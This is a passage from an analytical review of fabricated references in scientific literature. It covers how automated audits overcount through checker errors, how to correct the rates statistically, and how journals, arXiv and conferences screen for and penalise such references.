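Hand checks in neighbouring fields suggest how far the number of automatically flagged references can fall. *Testing Our Foundations* narrowed 464 suspicious references in computing education papers to 30 confirmed fabrications in 14 papers. The field's main conference had 3 fabrications in its 2025 proceedings and 17 in its 2026 proceedings. İlter's corrected audit of surveys on artificial intelligence found 13 fabrications among 9,012 references, or 0.144%, which is below Yin's estimate for arXiv but of the same order of magnitude.

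### Who or what produced the references

None of these teams could observe how a reference was produced. Topaz and colleagues list paper mills, deliberate misconduct and careless use of AI as possible causes, but say they can't distinguish between these from their audit. They add that changes in what PubMed Central indexes may have contributed to the rise. Sakai and colleagues warn against immediately blaming AI, because authors also copy faulty entries from Google Scholar and reference managers.

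Ansari found that one of the NeurIPS references, to a non-existent paper on depth estimation, had already appeared in the first version of an earlier preprint, whose authors later corrected it. Ansari suggests that a language model learned the reference from that preprint and repeated it. The NeurIPS authors could equally have copied it themselves, and the printed reference would look the same.

Yin and colleagues' best evidence about authors' habits is how thinly the unmatched references are spread. They compared the growth in papers where up to 10% of references had no match with the growth in papers where at least half had none:

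| Collection | Up to 10% unmatched | At least 50% unmatched |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | +3.6 percentage points | +0.1 |
| bioRxiv | +1.5 | +0.2 |
| SSRN | +7.4 | +2.0 |
| PubMed Central | +1.4 | +0.02 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that many authors take a chatbot's suggestions, most of them real, and fail to notice the false ones. If a few operators were instead mass-producing papers with wholly invented reference lists, the second column would have grown much more. The NeurIPS cases also fit this conclusion, since 49 of the 53 papers had only one or two fabricated references. The other four had between 4 and 13.

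But the thin spread of fabricated references across papers doesn't rule out paper mills. A mill that writes its manuscripts with a current language model would also produce reference lists with one or two fabricated references among many real ones. Its customers would appear in the data as unrelated authors, each with a slightly faulty paper. The higher rates for solo authors are better evidence against mills as the main source, because mills make money by selling several authorships on each paper. That argument is strongest for preprints, which people are also unlikely to buy when their employers reward journal articles.

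Topaz's audit contains the clearest candidate for organised production. In 2025 one surgical journal published 11 papers with the same two core authors, and these papers contained 15 fabricated references in total. The references concerned gene-editing diagnostics, vaccines designed with AI and markers in gut bacteria, an odd range for two authors in a surgical journal. Topaz told 林 that this cluster was more worrying than any single bad paper.

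Chance can't explain the cluster. At the 2025 rate of one affected paper in 458, two authors would need to write about 5,000 papers to expect 11 affected ones. But the 11 papers contain 15 fabricated references, or about 1.4 each, the same as the average for all 2,810 affected papers. The cluster is suspicious because the same two names recur on papers about unrelated subjects, which would be suspicious even if every reference were correct. Two ambitious colleagues who used a chatbot to write about whatever was fashionable could also produce this pattern, and a mill's customers don't typically appear as a constant pair.

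An audit of references alone can't separate a paper mill from a careless author, because both may use the same model, which fabricates references in the same way for each. A better design would start from Topaz's 2,810 papers and match each with an unaffected paper from the same journal and month. Researchers could then check both groups for signs of a mill, such as co-authors with no shared history, template wording, or a title that a seller had advertised. If the signs were equally common in both groups, mills would be an unlikely source of most of the fabrications. If the signs were concentrated in some of the affected papers, investigators would know which ones to pursue. To determine whether a mill produced a particular paper, they would still need evidence such as drafts, chatbot logs or a record of payment.

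## How measurement errors distort an audit

An automated audit's total includes the checker's mistakes as well as the fabricated references it finds. When fabrications are rare, the mistakes can easily outnumber them, and in one case mistakes accounted for the entire total.

In *The 17% Gap*, published in January, İlter (2026) reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on large language models and generative AI could not be traced. A reader's question led İlter to recheck the result and publish a corrected version in November under a new title, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* It covers the same 50 papers and finds 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.144%.

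### How the first audit arrived at 17%

In the first audit, software extracted 5,514 citations from PDFs of the papers, looked up any DOI or arXiv number, and searched Crossref and Semantic Scholar for the titles. İlter called a citation a "phantom" if its DOI didn't resolve or if neither database held a similar enough title. That applied to 939 citations, or 17.0%. Another 1,780 were "unknown", and İlter argued that 17.0% was probably too low because some of the unknowns would be phantoms too.

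İlter attributed 737 of the 939 phantoms to garbled text from the PDFs and described them as real papers, but still counted them in the 17.0%.

For the second audit, İlter used the LaTeX source files that authors upload to arXiv, which contain the reference list as text rather than a printed page. İlter also traced each of the 5,514 citations back to these lists, and this showed what had gone wrong.

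One fault was in the search pattern for DOIs. A DOI can contain letters, dots, colons and slashes, so the pattern accepted them all. When the PDF software dropped the space after a DOI, the pattern also matched the text that followed. The program looked up strings such as "10.1145/3544548.3581340.URL" with a web address attached, got no result, and recorded the DOI as invented. This explains 116 of the 154 citations with supposedly dead DOIs. In another 33, the DOI had been cut short, and five had the form of complete arXiv DOIs.

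The program also extracted no references from 16 of the 50 papers, so the results İlter reported for 50 papers used data from 34. The source files of the 16 missing papers contain 3,079 references, a third of the total, and nine of the 13 fabrications.

The phantoms include 208 "citations" that were not references. They have no corresponding entry in the source files, and İlter concludes that they were probably pieces of tables, captions and broken lines.

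| What the 939 phantoms were | Number |
|---|---|
| Real works that the second audit's program verified | 652 |
| Real works with a faulty identifier, web pages and similar sources, or references not checked | 42 |
| References that İlter reviewed by hand, none of them fabricated | 37 |
| No corresponding reference in the source files | 208 |

None of the 939 was a fabrication, so the first audit's precision was zero. Its sensitivity was also zero, because it caught none of the 13 real fabrications. Nine were in the skipped papers, and the other four aren't among the 5,514 traced citations, so the software must have missed them or garbled them beyond recognition.

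İlter gave a 95% confidence interval of 16.0% to 18.0% for the first result, but the corrected rate is more than 100 times lower. Such an interval accounts for chance in which citations were sampled, but not for mistakes in reading them, so adding more PDFs would only have narrowed the interval around the same wrong figure.

İlter has withdrawn the 17.0% figure, the argument that it was too low, and a projection based on it. The projection assumed that each generation of surveys copies from the last, and it implied that half of all citations would be bad within about 3.7 generations. With 0.144% in place of 17.0%, the same formula gives about 480 generations.

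Using source files doesn't prevent every error, because the records that a checker compares references with can also be wrong. *Testing Our Foundations* reports a hand check of 828 references whose authors seemed not to match the database of the computing society ACM. The largest group, 229 references, was correct in the printed papers but wrong in ACM's stored copies of the reference lists, where an "et al." had been lost or the surname Chesñevar had become "Ches nevar".

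### Chimeric references

Nine of the 13 fabrications are chimeric. The REPE reference, for example, names a real method and a real conference, and its DOI has a real publisher's prefix. Someone who checks only one of these will be reassured, although no paper has all three.

Comparing authors flagged only two of the nine. It missed five because the title search never found the real work behind them. The program classed the other two as variants of real titles, a group in which the author lists mostly agreed. Only four of the 67 references it flagged for having similar titles and different authors were fabricated.

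Other hand checks have also found many chimeric references, though the shares aren't strictly comparable. In *Testing Our Foundations*, 17 of the 30 confirmed fabrications combine a real title with false details. All 17 list at least one false author, and seven also list at least one correct author. One of the 27 partly real NeurIPS references in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* describes MuSR, a real paper on reasoning tests, but omits two of its authors, adds another and names the wrong conference. İlter would probably have counted this reference as a real work with altered details.

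Theyield of chimeric references also depends on how a checker chooses which references to examine. A program that starts with references it can't find will mostly pick up works that are wholly invented, because a chimeric reference often leads to something real. An audit can therefore report few chimeric references because its method misses them.

Several wrong details in one entry are a more useful sign of fabrication than a single wrong detail. Li and colleagues found an average of 2.24 different kinds of error per reference among those that their program flagged and conference chairs had confirmed as fabricated. İlter suggests searching later papers for these distinctive combinations of authors, titles and identifiers to find out whether authors copy published fabrications, a question nobody has yet answered.

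### "Not found" and "not checked"

When a look-up fails, İlter's second program records the reference as "not checked" rather than "not found". Confusing the two can ruin an audit. Suppose that for 1% of İlter's references, the one look-up that would have found the work failed temporarily. A program that counted failed look-ups as "not found" would report 90 real works as missing, about seven times the number of fabrications. Such failures are common because databases limit automated queries. During İlter's second round of searches, the computer science bibliography DBLP could not be used and arXiv's title search stopped partway through, so the later references were searched in OpenAlex alone.

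Kim and colleagues encountered a more extreme case when they tested the model DeepSeek-R1 on 448 recent references. It returned errors for 151 of them, including all 148 fabricated ones. Its sensitivity would have been zero if errors were counted as "real" and 100% if they were counted as "fabricated", and the researchers sensibly reported no figure.

Unresolved references can also be a large share of the total. Florath (2026), in *Measuring Citations to Predatory Journals at Scale*, checked the references in arXiv papers against lists of journals that charge fees without proper review. For 34.7% of the eligible references, the tool couldn't classify the journal as predatory or legitimate. Florath reports these separately and calculates how far they could change the result. An auditor of fabricated references can do the same with those still unresolved after a few more attempts.

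### Precision when fabrications are rare

An audit without such software faults will still raise false alarms. Precision is the share of flagged references that are in fact fabricated, and it depends on the base rate as well as on the checker:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

The numerator is the share of all references that are fabricated and flagged. The denominator adds to this the share that are real but flagged by mistake.

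In the second audit, İlter's program flagged 49 references on its first pass. Five were among the 13 fabrications, so its sensitivity was 38%. The other 44 were false alarms among 8,999 references not judged fabricated, so its specificity was 99.5%. Its precision was 5 out of 49, or 10%.

These papers contain almost 700 real references for every fabricated one, so even with a specificity of 99.5%, the program produced more false alarms than there were fabrications to find. Greater sensitivity wouldn't have helped much. If the program had caught all 13 fabrications with the same 44 false alarms, its precision would still have been only 23%.

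The table shows the precision of a checker with 90% sensitivity at three base rates. The first is İlter's, the second is the rate Kim and colleagues consider realistic for a conference, and the third is close to the share of problematic references in Badalova and Mayr's test of five free tools.

| Specificity | Base rate 0.144% | Base rate 2% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.5% | 26.9% | 88.5% |
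| 99% | 11.5% | 64.7% | 97.5% |
| 99.9% | 56.5% | 94.8% | 99.7% |
| 99.99% | 92.9% | 99.5% | Over 99.9% |

At İlter's base rate, this checker needs a specificity of about 99.99%, or one false alarm in roughly 7,000 real references, to reach 90% precision. The first column also shows why a tool can perform well in a test where a third of the references are fake and then be nearly useless on ordinary papers.

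Kim and colleagues calculated precision for the checkers they tested. At a base rate of 2%, Gemini 2.5 Pro working from memory reached about 16%, the highest of any checker they had not designed themselves. At a base rate of 0.144%, its precision would be 1.4%, or one fabrication in about 70 flags. Ranking the checkers by precision gives the same order at any base rate, because the order depends only on how often each one flags fabricated references compared with real ones. An auditor can therefore use a published ranking to help choose a tool, but a published precision figure applies only to collections with a similar base rate.

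A checker with low precision can still be useful if people review its flags. A small team could check all 464 candidates in *Testing Our Foundations*, even though only 30 were confirmed fabrications, a precision of 6.5%. An auditor distorts the result by publishing the number of flags as if it were the number of fabrications.

### Correcting the total

An auditor who only wants to know how common fabrications are doesn't need to identify each one. If the checker's error rates are known, a formula can remove their effect from the total. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it for medical tests, where Rogan and Gladen introduced it in 1978. They start with the share of people who test positive, which here becomes the share of references flagged:

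flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

İlter's first pass flagged 49 of 9,012 references, or 0.544%. With a sensitivity of 38.46% and a specificity of 99.51%, the formula gives the true rate of 0.144%. This match is guaranteed because both error rates were calculated from the same references.

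Error rates measured on one collection can give a wrong estimate when an auditor applies them to another. Suppose an auditor ran the same program on a new set of papers, got the same flagged rate, and assumed a specificity of 99.6%. The estimate would be 0.38%, more than two and a half times the original, though the two specificities differ by eight false alarms in 9,000 references. With an assumed specificity of 99.4%, the estimate would be −0.15%, which is impossible. Edwards and colleagues explain that an impossible result means the assumed error rates don't fit the data. If a wrong specificity gives a positive estimate, the auditor gets no such warning.

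Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, point out the same problem with tests for rare diseases. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a Stanford team tested a sample of people in Santa Clara County, California, and 1.5% were positive. The team's 95% interval for the infection rate was 0.7% to 1.8%. *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (2020) widens it to between 0.3% and 2.4%, mainly to allow for differences in accuracy between laboratories. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* gives the test's specificity as 99.5%, with a plausible range from 98.8% to 99.8%. At the bottom of that range, 1.2% of uninfected people would test positive, so false positives would account for most of the 1.5%.

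The accuracy of the correction depends on how many known cases were used to estimate the error rates. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV, and the correction reduces this to 2.4%. But the specificity was estimated from only 32 women without HIV, one of whom tested positive. The corrected figure has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the figure, and about four-fifths of the variance comes from the specificity estimate.

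İlter's error rates come from a much larger set but are still too uncertain to use elsewhere with confidence. With 44 false alarms in 8,999 references, the true specificity could plausibly be between 99.34% and 99.64%. An auditor who applied this estimate to new references and found the same flagged rate could report only that between 0% and about 0.5% of them were fabricated.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the same correction to language models that grade other models' answers. They show that uncorrected rates overestimate low true rates and underestimate high ones. For İlter's first pass, the two kinds of error cancel out at a true rate of about 0.8%. At a true rate of 0.144%, the flagged rate is nearly four times the true rate. In a collection where 2% of references were fabricated, the same program would flag only about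 1.25%.

### Error rates that change

The correction also assumes that the checker's error rate is the same throughout the collection. But Kim and colleagues found that GPT-5.1, judging from memory, wrongly flagged 41.1% of the real references in their main set, which date mostly from 2021 to 2023, and 75.9% of real references from 2024 and 2025. A model tends to flag recent papers that it doesn't recognise.

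Someone who used this checker to compare cited works from those two periods would see the flagged share nearly double even if nobody had fabricated anything. Databases that are slow to index new papers could produce a similar but smaller increase. Zhao and colleagues' subtraction of the November 2022 level has a similar weakness.

Commercial models can also change while keeping the same name. Kim and colleagues measured a false-alarm rate for Claude Opus 4.7 of 7.2% in May 2026 and 15.4% in September on the same set of references. Rewording the instructions changed a model's false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. An error rate measured in May, or with different instructions, is therefore a poor basis for correcting a September audit.

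When error rates differ between groups, Edwards and colleagues recommend estimating them separately and correcting each group by its own rates. For references, that means hand-checking a sample from every year or field to be compared.

### Why clustering widens the uncertainty

Two of İlter's 50 papers contain 11 of the 13 fabricated references, seven in one and four in the other. An ordinary confidence interval for the fabrication rate, calculated as if the 9,012 references were independent, runs from 0.08% to 0.25%.

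An author who pastes one invented reference from a chatbot is likely to paste others. The seven fabrications in one paper reflect the habits of one author or team, so they provide much less information about other authors than seven fabrications in seven papers would. The interval should depend mostly on the number of papers, which is only 50.

A cluster bootstrap accounts for the concentration of fabricated references in a few papers. It draws 50 papers at random from the 50 in the sample, putting each one back after drawing it, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then calculates the fabrication rate for that draw and repeats the process thousands of times. In about 13% of draws, neither of the two worst papers appears and the rate is close to zero. In others, one of them appears three or four times and the rate more than doubles. The middle 95% of the results runs from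 roughly 0.01% to 0.3%, a range about twice as wide as the ordinary interval.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), researchers used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. In each of 10,000 rounds, they redrew whole papers from a set of 82, redrew the model's sensitivity and specificity to reflect the limited number of hand-labelled pairs, and applied the correction formula. The resulting interval allows for uncertainty from both the sample of papers and the estimates of the model's accuracy. An audit of references could use the same procedure.

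False alarms can cluster as well. In İlter's sample, four papers account for 21 of the 41 real works with faulty identifiers, perhaps because their authors used the same reference manager or copied from the same source. A checker's specificity in a few papers can therefore be well above or below its average.

### Designing a more reliable audit

Where source files exist, an auditor should read references from them, but these files can also introduce errors. Florath found that many authors upload a whole database of references and let the software pick out the ones they cite. The bibliography files of 167,727 arXiv papers held 113 million entries, of which Florath could confirm only 8.7 million as cited. One file had 113,114 entries. Unless the auditor first removes the uncited entries, the fabrication rate will mostly reflect references that readers never see.

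Not every paper has such a file. Florath's method could cover only 59% of arXiv's submissions in 2025. Mathematics made up 7.2% of the papers it covered and 26.2% of those it left out, so an audit limited to these files represents some fields much better than others. For papers without these files, the auditor has to extract references from PDFs or other formats and should report extraction failures separately. Counting the references extracted from each paper would have revealed the first audit's biggest gap, because when the count for a survey is zero, the software has almost certainly failed.

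People should then check the flagged references, which keeps false alarms out of the total and is usually practical because there are few of them. This step still takes considerable judgement. In İlter's second audit, nobody else reviewed the 326 verdicts, and İlter reached 280 of them from the record the program had found and personal knowledge, without a separate search. Four references remained unresolved, and if all four were fabricated, the rate would be 0.19%. Having a second person independently judge at least a sample would show how often two careful readers disagree.

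Fabrications that the checker missed are much harder to find. After İlter's first pass, eight remained among 8,963 unflagged references. A random sample of 500 would have had a 63% chance of containing none of them, and an auditor would have needed to check about 2,800 for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Florath uses the rule of three. If a random sample of *n* references contains no missed cases, the missed share is probably below 3/*n*. For a sample of 3,000, that limit is about 0.1%, or nine of the 8,963 references, which is more than the program actually missed. Florath decided against such a sample because of the work involved and instead tested the program on outside lists of problematic journals.

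An auditor can reduce the work by sampling most heavily where misses are likely, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. All eight of İlter's misses were among the partial title matches, a far smaller group than the full list. Another way is to mix known fabrications, including chimeric ones, into the input and count how many the checker catches. Fabrications already caught in published papers are better for this than ones made by altering a single field, though they leave out the kinds that earlier checkers never caught.

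The hand-checked sample also needs enough real references. Lee and colleagues choose the mix that gives the narrowest interval for a fixed amount of checking. When fabrications are as rare as in İlter's papers, nearly all the checking should go to real references, because a small error in specificity changes the estimate more than a large error in sensitivity. The auditor still needs some fabrications. With only 13, a measured sensitivity of 38% means the true value could be anywhere from about 18% to 65%.

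Finally, an audit should publish its individual results, its code, and its error rates with the counts behind them. It should also give the date, the version of any language model it used and the instructions the model received. İlter could trace the faults because the first audit's data and most of its code were in an open archive. But İlter can no longer reproduce the step that labelled dead DOIs as confirmed hallucinations, because the archive doesn't include the version of the program that did it.

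## Reference screening at journals, preprint servers and conferences

A false alarm at a journal can lead to an author losing a publication, whereas in an audit it makes a percentage slightly too high. But editors can ask the author about the reference before deciding, which an auditor of millions of papers can't do.

### How much screening finds

Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, told Naddaf and Quill that 25% of about 100 submissions in January 2026 had to be rejected because of fake references. Johnston uses the plagiarism detector iThenticate to compare each manuscript's references with published bibliographies, then searches by hand for any that match oddly or only in part. This works because other authors have usually cited a genuine work before, while an invented one shares only fragments with real entries. The method would miss an invented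 reference that several papers have copied.

The publisher Frontiers reports a much lower figure. Its software flags about 5% of manuscripts for possible reference problems, including references to irrelevant or retracted work. The company says that not every flag is a real problem. Johnston's 25% counts rejections after a manual check, but it comes from one journal in one month. Even if January was typical, the journal's long-run rate could be between about 17% and 34%.

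The machine-learning conference ICLR hired GPTZero to screen submissions for 2026. The company checked more than 700,000 references and flagged 9,000 for people to examine. The conference's chairs told Naddaf and Quill that about 1,000 manuscripts contained flagged references and that they rejected every manuscript in which they found a hallucinated reference. They would not say how many they rejected, so outsiders can't calculate how often the flags were right.

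Nature's news team and Grounded AI also examined more than 4,000 publications from 2025, in equal numbers from Elsevier, Sage, Springer Nature, Taylor & Francis and Wiley. Grounded AI's program scored each publication's risk by how many serious reference errors it had and how typical those errors were of language models. To find out which errors were typical, the company had two models write 20,000 papers. The journalists then checked the 100 riskiest publications by hand. In 65, at least one reference pointed to a work that did not seem to exist. In 22, the suspicious references were genuine. The journalists couldn't settle the other 13, some of which cited regional journals in languages other than English.

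Sixty-five in 4,000 is about 1.6%, or seven times the share Topaz and colleagues found in biomedical papers from the same year. The gap is not surprising, since the Nature sample covered all subjects and included references without a PubMed ID. The 1.6% is a minimum for this sample, because a few hundred more publications had some risk and nobody checked them by hand. Naddaf and Quill's estimate of more than 110,000 affected publications in 2025 is rougher, because it assumes that the rest of the literature resembles what these five publishers put out.

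Grounded AI's chief executive says the program flags about ten times as many problematic references in submissions as in published work, which suggests that publishers stop most of them. But Yin and colleagues estimate that about 85% of the fabricated references in bioRxiv preprints remained in the published versions. Journals may reject the worst manuscripts but rarely correct the reference lists of those they accept. A rejected manuscript can also appear elsewhere.

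### Reference checks beside paper-mill checks

Many publishers share a screening system, the Integrity Hub, run by their trade association STM. STM (2026) reports that, as of September 2025, the Hub used 20 tools to screen 200,000 papers a month for more than 50 publishers, and intercepted about 1,000 of them (0.5%) as suspected paper-mill products.

STM describes the Hub as searching for patterns that indicate paper mills and other integrity problems. It does not mention testing whether cited works exist, although some tools that publishers can add may do so. The reference check that STM has announced instead lets publishers look up a manuscript's references on PubPeer, as the association explains in *Integrity Hub continues to gain momentum with inclusion of PubPeer database*. Such a lookup may well find comments on a paper-mill product, but it won't find any on an invented work.

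STM's *Safeguarding Scholarly Communication* (2026), based on interviews with 18 specialists at 13 organisations, lists references among the things publishers screen at submission, along with email addresses, researchers' ORCID identifiers, text, images and signs of coordination between manuscripts. One publisher runs its checks at submission, at revision and again just before acceptance. Checking references at revision matters because an author may ask a chatbot for more after a reviewer complains that the list is too short.

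IOP Publishing now checks for hallucinated references at submission, and Eggleton, its head of research integrity, stresses that people still verify the results. Springer Nature uses a program to find irrelevant references. According to *New research integrity AI tool added to Springer Nature’s growing portfolio* (2025), it runs alongside tools to detect machine-generated fake content and problem images, and staff examine any manuscript with several irrelevant references before deciding whether to withdraw it.

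Medical journals have added similar checks. 林 (2026), in *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编*, interviewed Sabine Kleinert, who is responsible for research integrity at the *Lancet* journals. Their software flags references it can't verify in databases when a manuscript arrives, and editors check further during review. Kleinert says current tools can't always recognise highly realistic fabrications. The *Science* journals also use automated checks, and a spokesperson quoted by 李 and 梅 (2026), in *谁的锅？*, said they had found no fake references in their published papers. The journals have not said how many fabrications their tools miss, so it is unclear how reassuring this is.

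### What happens to the manuscript

Publishers respond to the same fault in very different ways. The first four rows of the table come from Naddaf and Quill, and the fifth from Kleinert's interview.

| Publisher or journal | Response to fabricated references in a submission |
|---|---|
| Springer Nature | Withdraws the submission |
| Sage and Taylor & Francis | May reject it, or ask for a revision if the errors don't affect the conclusions or suggest wider misconduct |
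| Wiley | May ask the author to clarify minor issues |
| *Review of International Political Economy* | Rejects it and bars the authors from resubmitting the work |
| *Lancet* journals | Reject it, even after initially accepting it, and may contact the authors' institution if the problem is common |

Taylor & Francis publishes the *Review of International Political Economy*, so an editor can be stricter than the publisher.

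Some Chinese journals have announced heavier penalties. *人工智能虚构史料、伪造文献频现，多家期刊声明抵制* (岳, 2026) describes the rules that the journal *Science Technology and Engineering* published in October. If its editors confirm fabricated references, they reject the manuscript and enter it in a database of dishonest authors. If they have already published the paper, they retract it. They then refuse submissions from all its authors for three to five years, or permanently, and may inform employers and funders. The same rules cover authors who list works they haven't read or who knowingly cite a real work for something it does not contain, and checking that the references exist would not detect either practice.

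### arXiv's one-year suspension

On 14 May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced on X a penalty for authors who submit unchecked output from a language model. He wrote that the penalty requires "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check the output, and gave hallucinated references as an example. Other examples, quoted by 404 Media, are a chatbot's offer to make changes and a note telling the author to fill in the real numbers. The penalty is a one-year ban, after which a peer-reviewed venue must accept the author's work before arXiv will post it.

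arXiv finds these papers with a detection algorithm and through complaints from readers. A section chair must confirm the penalty before arXiv imposes it, according to The Next Web, and authors can appeal. In July arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a somewhat milder procedure to CERN Courier (2026). Suspended authors can ask for reinstatement after the year, and arXiv requires peer-reviewed work from them "in a number of cases", depending on the reason for the suspension. After three such papers there is typically no further restriction.

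arXiv normally holds all co-authors responsible, provided they agreed to be authors. In large teams, where people work on their own specialities and trust colleagues to do the same, ScienceAlert calls it harsh to ban everyone for one person's reference, and points out that arXiv has no equivalent ban for poor evidence or illogical arguments. Sigurðsson's answer covers only the extreme case. If the offending paper came from a collaboration of thousands, arXiv would leave the main sanction to the collaboration and might suspend the person who posted it. A student with four co-authors has no such exemption.

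The rule may also take too much work to enforce. Reese Richardson, who studies research fraud, told Times Higher Education (*Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*, 2026) that arXiv would have to judge thousands of manuscripts a year and answer the appeals. If it pursued only a few, the risk of punishment might be too low to deter anyone. Anna Abalkina, who investigates paper mills, welcomed the ban as a measure aimed mainly at mills.

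Suspensions would work best if a few people were responsible for most fabricated references. The psychologist Brian Nosek told Nature that informal evidence suggests a few people are responsible for most low-quality AI-generated papers in general. But Yin and colleagues found unmatched references spread thinly over many papers, so suspending the most prolific offenders would probably remove only a small share of fabricated references.

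### ACL's rejections after acceptance

The language technology conference ACL checked the final versions of the papers it had accepted for 2026 and found references to non-existent literature in more than 100. In an ACL statement, the four programme chairs say that software flagged possible problems, and that they and other senior organisers then reviewed every flag to confirm that the works did not exist. They desk-rejected the papers, removing them without another round of review, although some authors might already have arranged to travel.

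Reviewers had caught many other non-existent references earlier, and the conference had rejected those submissions too. Reviewers had therefore missed the references in the 100 or so accepted papers. The chairs note that they could use the automated system at that point because the papers were about to be published and no longer had to be anonymous.

The chairs treat a non-existent reference as a breach of their ethics policy whether a person or a model wrote it, so they don't have to prove that an author used a chatbot. Their statement describes no appeal. In a later update, following a meeting with ACL's executive, they added that affected papers must go through the normal resubmission process. Authors can correct the references and resubmit, but they can't get the paper back into the 2026 proceedings just by replacing the bad entry. Unlike arXiv's penalty, this one applies to the paper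 and not to the authors' other work.

### What a fabricated reference proves

Dietterich defends the ban by arguing that arXiv can't trust anything in a paper whose authors didn't check the model's output. If they missed something as simple as a nonexistent reference, they may also have missed errors in the data or proofs.

After GPTZero found fabricated references in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS, the conference's board acknowledged in a statement to Goldman that 1.1% of papers might have incorrect references because of language models, but said that their content was "not necessarily invalidated" (Goldman, 2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*). For instance, an author might have given a model a partial description of a real paper and asked for a formatted reference.

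*PNAS* retracted a commentary on the ageing brain in July after editors noticed references they couldn't verify. Most of the dozen or so references did not appear in public databases. 谁的锅？, an article by Li and Mei, reports the commentary authors' explanation that they had asked Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of PubMed IDs into formatted references and had not checked the result. If this account is true, the authors had chosen real papers and the software replaced them. Rao and Callison-Burch's experiment with BibTeX entries showed that this can happen. *PNAS* also objected to an AI-generated figure, so the case doesn't show whether the references alone would have led to a retraction.

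The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The board is right that a bad reference doesn't make a theorem false or an experiment fail. Dietterich is concerned with whether a reader can rely on work that nobody has reviewed, and evidence of carelessness is a reason for doubt even if every result is correct. The strength of that reason depends on how common such carelessness is among authors whose results are sound. Tay cites a survey in which 41.5% of 97 researchers said they copied BibTeX references without checking them, though many of them presumably take more care over their data.

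GPTZero's chief executive told Goldman that about half of the affected NeurIPS papers were probably AI-generated or involved heavy AI use. This would support Dietterich's suspicion if the proportion were much lower among other NeurIPS papers, but the company gave no figure for them. The blog post *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), whose title mocks the board's position, raises the question of whether a conference should retract such papers, let authors correct them, or reject them in future. A conference could reject papers even if it does not believe their results are wrong, to give authors a reason to check their references.

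The number of fabrications matters too. Tay mentions a machine-learning book that Springer Nature retracted because it couldn't verify 25 of the 46 references and no longer had confidence in the book. One corrupted entry in a list of 60 is much weaker evidence. Springer Nature's Chris Graf told Naddaf and Quill that the company corrects a paper if its authors can document how the error arose, for example through a translation tool, and show that the rest is reliable. He said such references more often reflect broader problems with the content.

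How much a non-existent reference matters also depends on its role in the paper. The ethicists David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini argue that non-existent references in a review or a bibliometric study amount to data fabrication when they serve as data that directly support the findings. If a review counts 20 trials and three don't exist, its result is wrong, whereas a non-existent reference in the opening paragraph of a laboratory study doesn't affect that study's results.

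### Why paper-mill cases need several signs

A journal can confirm that a cited work doesn't exist by searching for it, but it can rarely confirm a sale of authorship that way. Eggleton writes that IOP Publishing seldom sees direct evidence, such as an agreement or a payment, and instead finds patterns that look concerning but are hard to prove.

Combining several signs makes it easier to identify papers from mills. As a hypothetical example, suppose 2% of submissions come from mills, and a certain sign appears in half of mill papers but only 5% of genuine ones. A paper with that sign has a 17% chance of coming from a mill. With two such signs the chance is 67%, and with three it is 95%. These figures hold only if the signs are independent. Five invented references pasted from one chatbot answer are closer to one sign than to five, because they share a source.

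The *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted a paper in May 2026 whose author had used generative AI to find sources and had not verified them. The journal also found evidence of manipulated peer review, though 李 and 梅 report that it declined to give details. Manipulated review is enough for a retraction by itself. COPE updated its guidance in 2025 to make retraction appropriate when somebody has compromised peer review or publication, for example through fake reviewers, a paper mill or citation manipulation.

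So one confirmed fabrication justifies correcting the reference and examining the rest of the paper, but not treating the paper as a mill product.

### What a clean reference list leaves open

A review on PREreview, a website for reviews of preprints, raises a more basic objection to relying on existence checks. Software can repair a reference list until every entry exists, so the list passes the check, but the paper is no more trustworthy if the references are still irrelevant to the claims they are cited for.

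Authors can already use free checkers to replace invented references with whatever real work the software suggests. A careless author may then be harder to catch, because the invented reference was the clearest sign that nobody had checked the list. As more authors screen their own lists, editors will learn less from a clean result about how those authors worked.

Existence checks are still worth running because they keep references to non-existent works out of the literature. But an editor can't skip other checks just because a reference passes. Somebody has to read the cited works that support a paper's main claims.

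### Wrong accusations and missed cases

An author wrongly accused by a journal may lose an accepted paper, be barred from posting preprints for a year or, under the strictest rules, lose the right to publish in a society's journals. STM warns that public accusations can harm the reputations of authors who are later cleared, and complex investigations can take months or years.

When screening misses a fabricated reference, readers waste time looking for the work, and researchers may find their names on claims they never made. In March the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* wrote to six scholars to apologise for an article that had falsely cited them and to say that the journal had retracted it. One of them, the Harvard historian of science Sarah Richardson, told Retraction Watch (*Above and beyond*, 2026) that most such citations probably never come to light. Topaz and colleagues found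 that publishers had acted on fewer than 2% of affected papers, which suggests the same.

Editors' own writing needs screening too. Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* (2026) reports that Taylor & Francis is investigating an editorial on academic freedom that contains several fake references. Two journal editors published the editorial in their own journal in May.

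How sure an editor should be before acting depends on the relative size of the two costs. If *p* is the probability that a flagged reference is fabricated, acting is worthwhile when

*p* > cost of a wrong accusation ÷ (cost of a wrong accusation + cost of a missed case)

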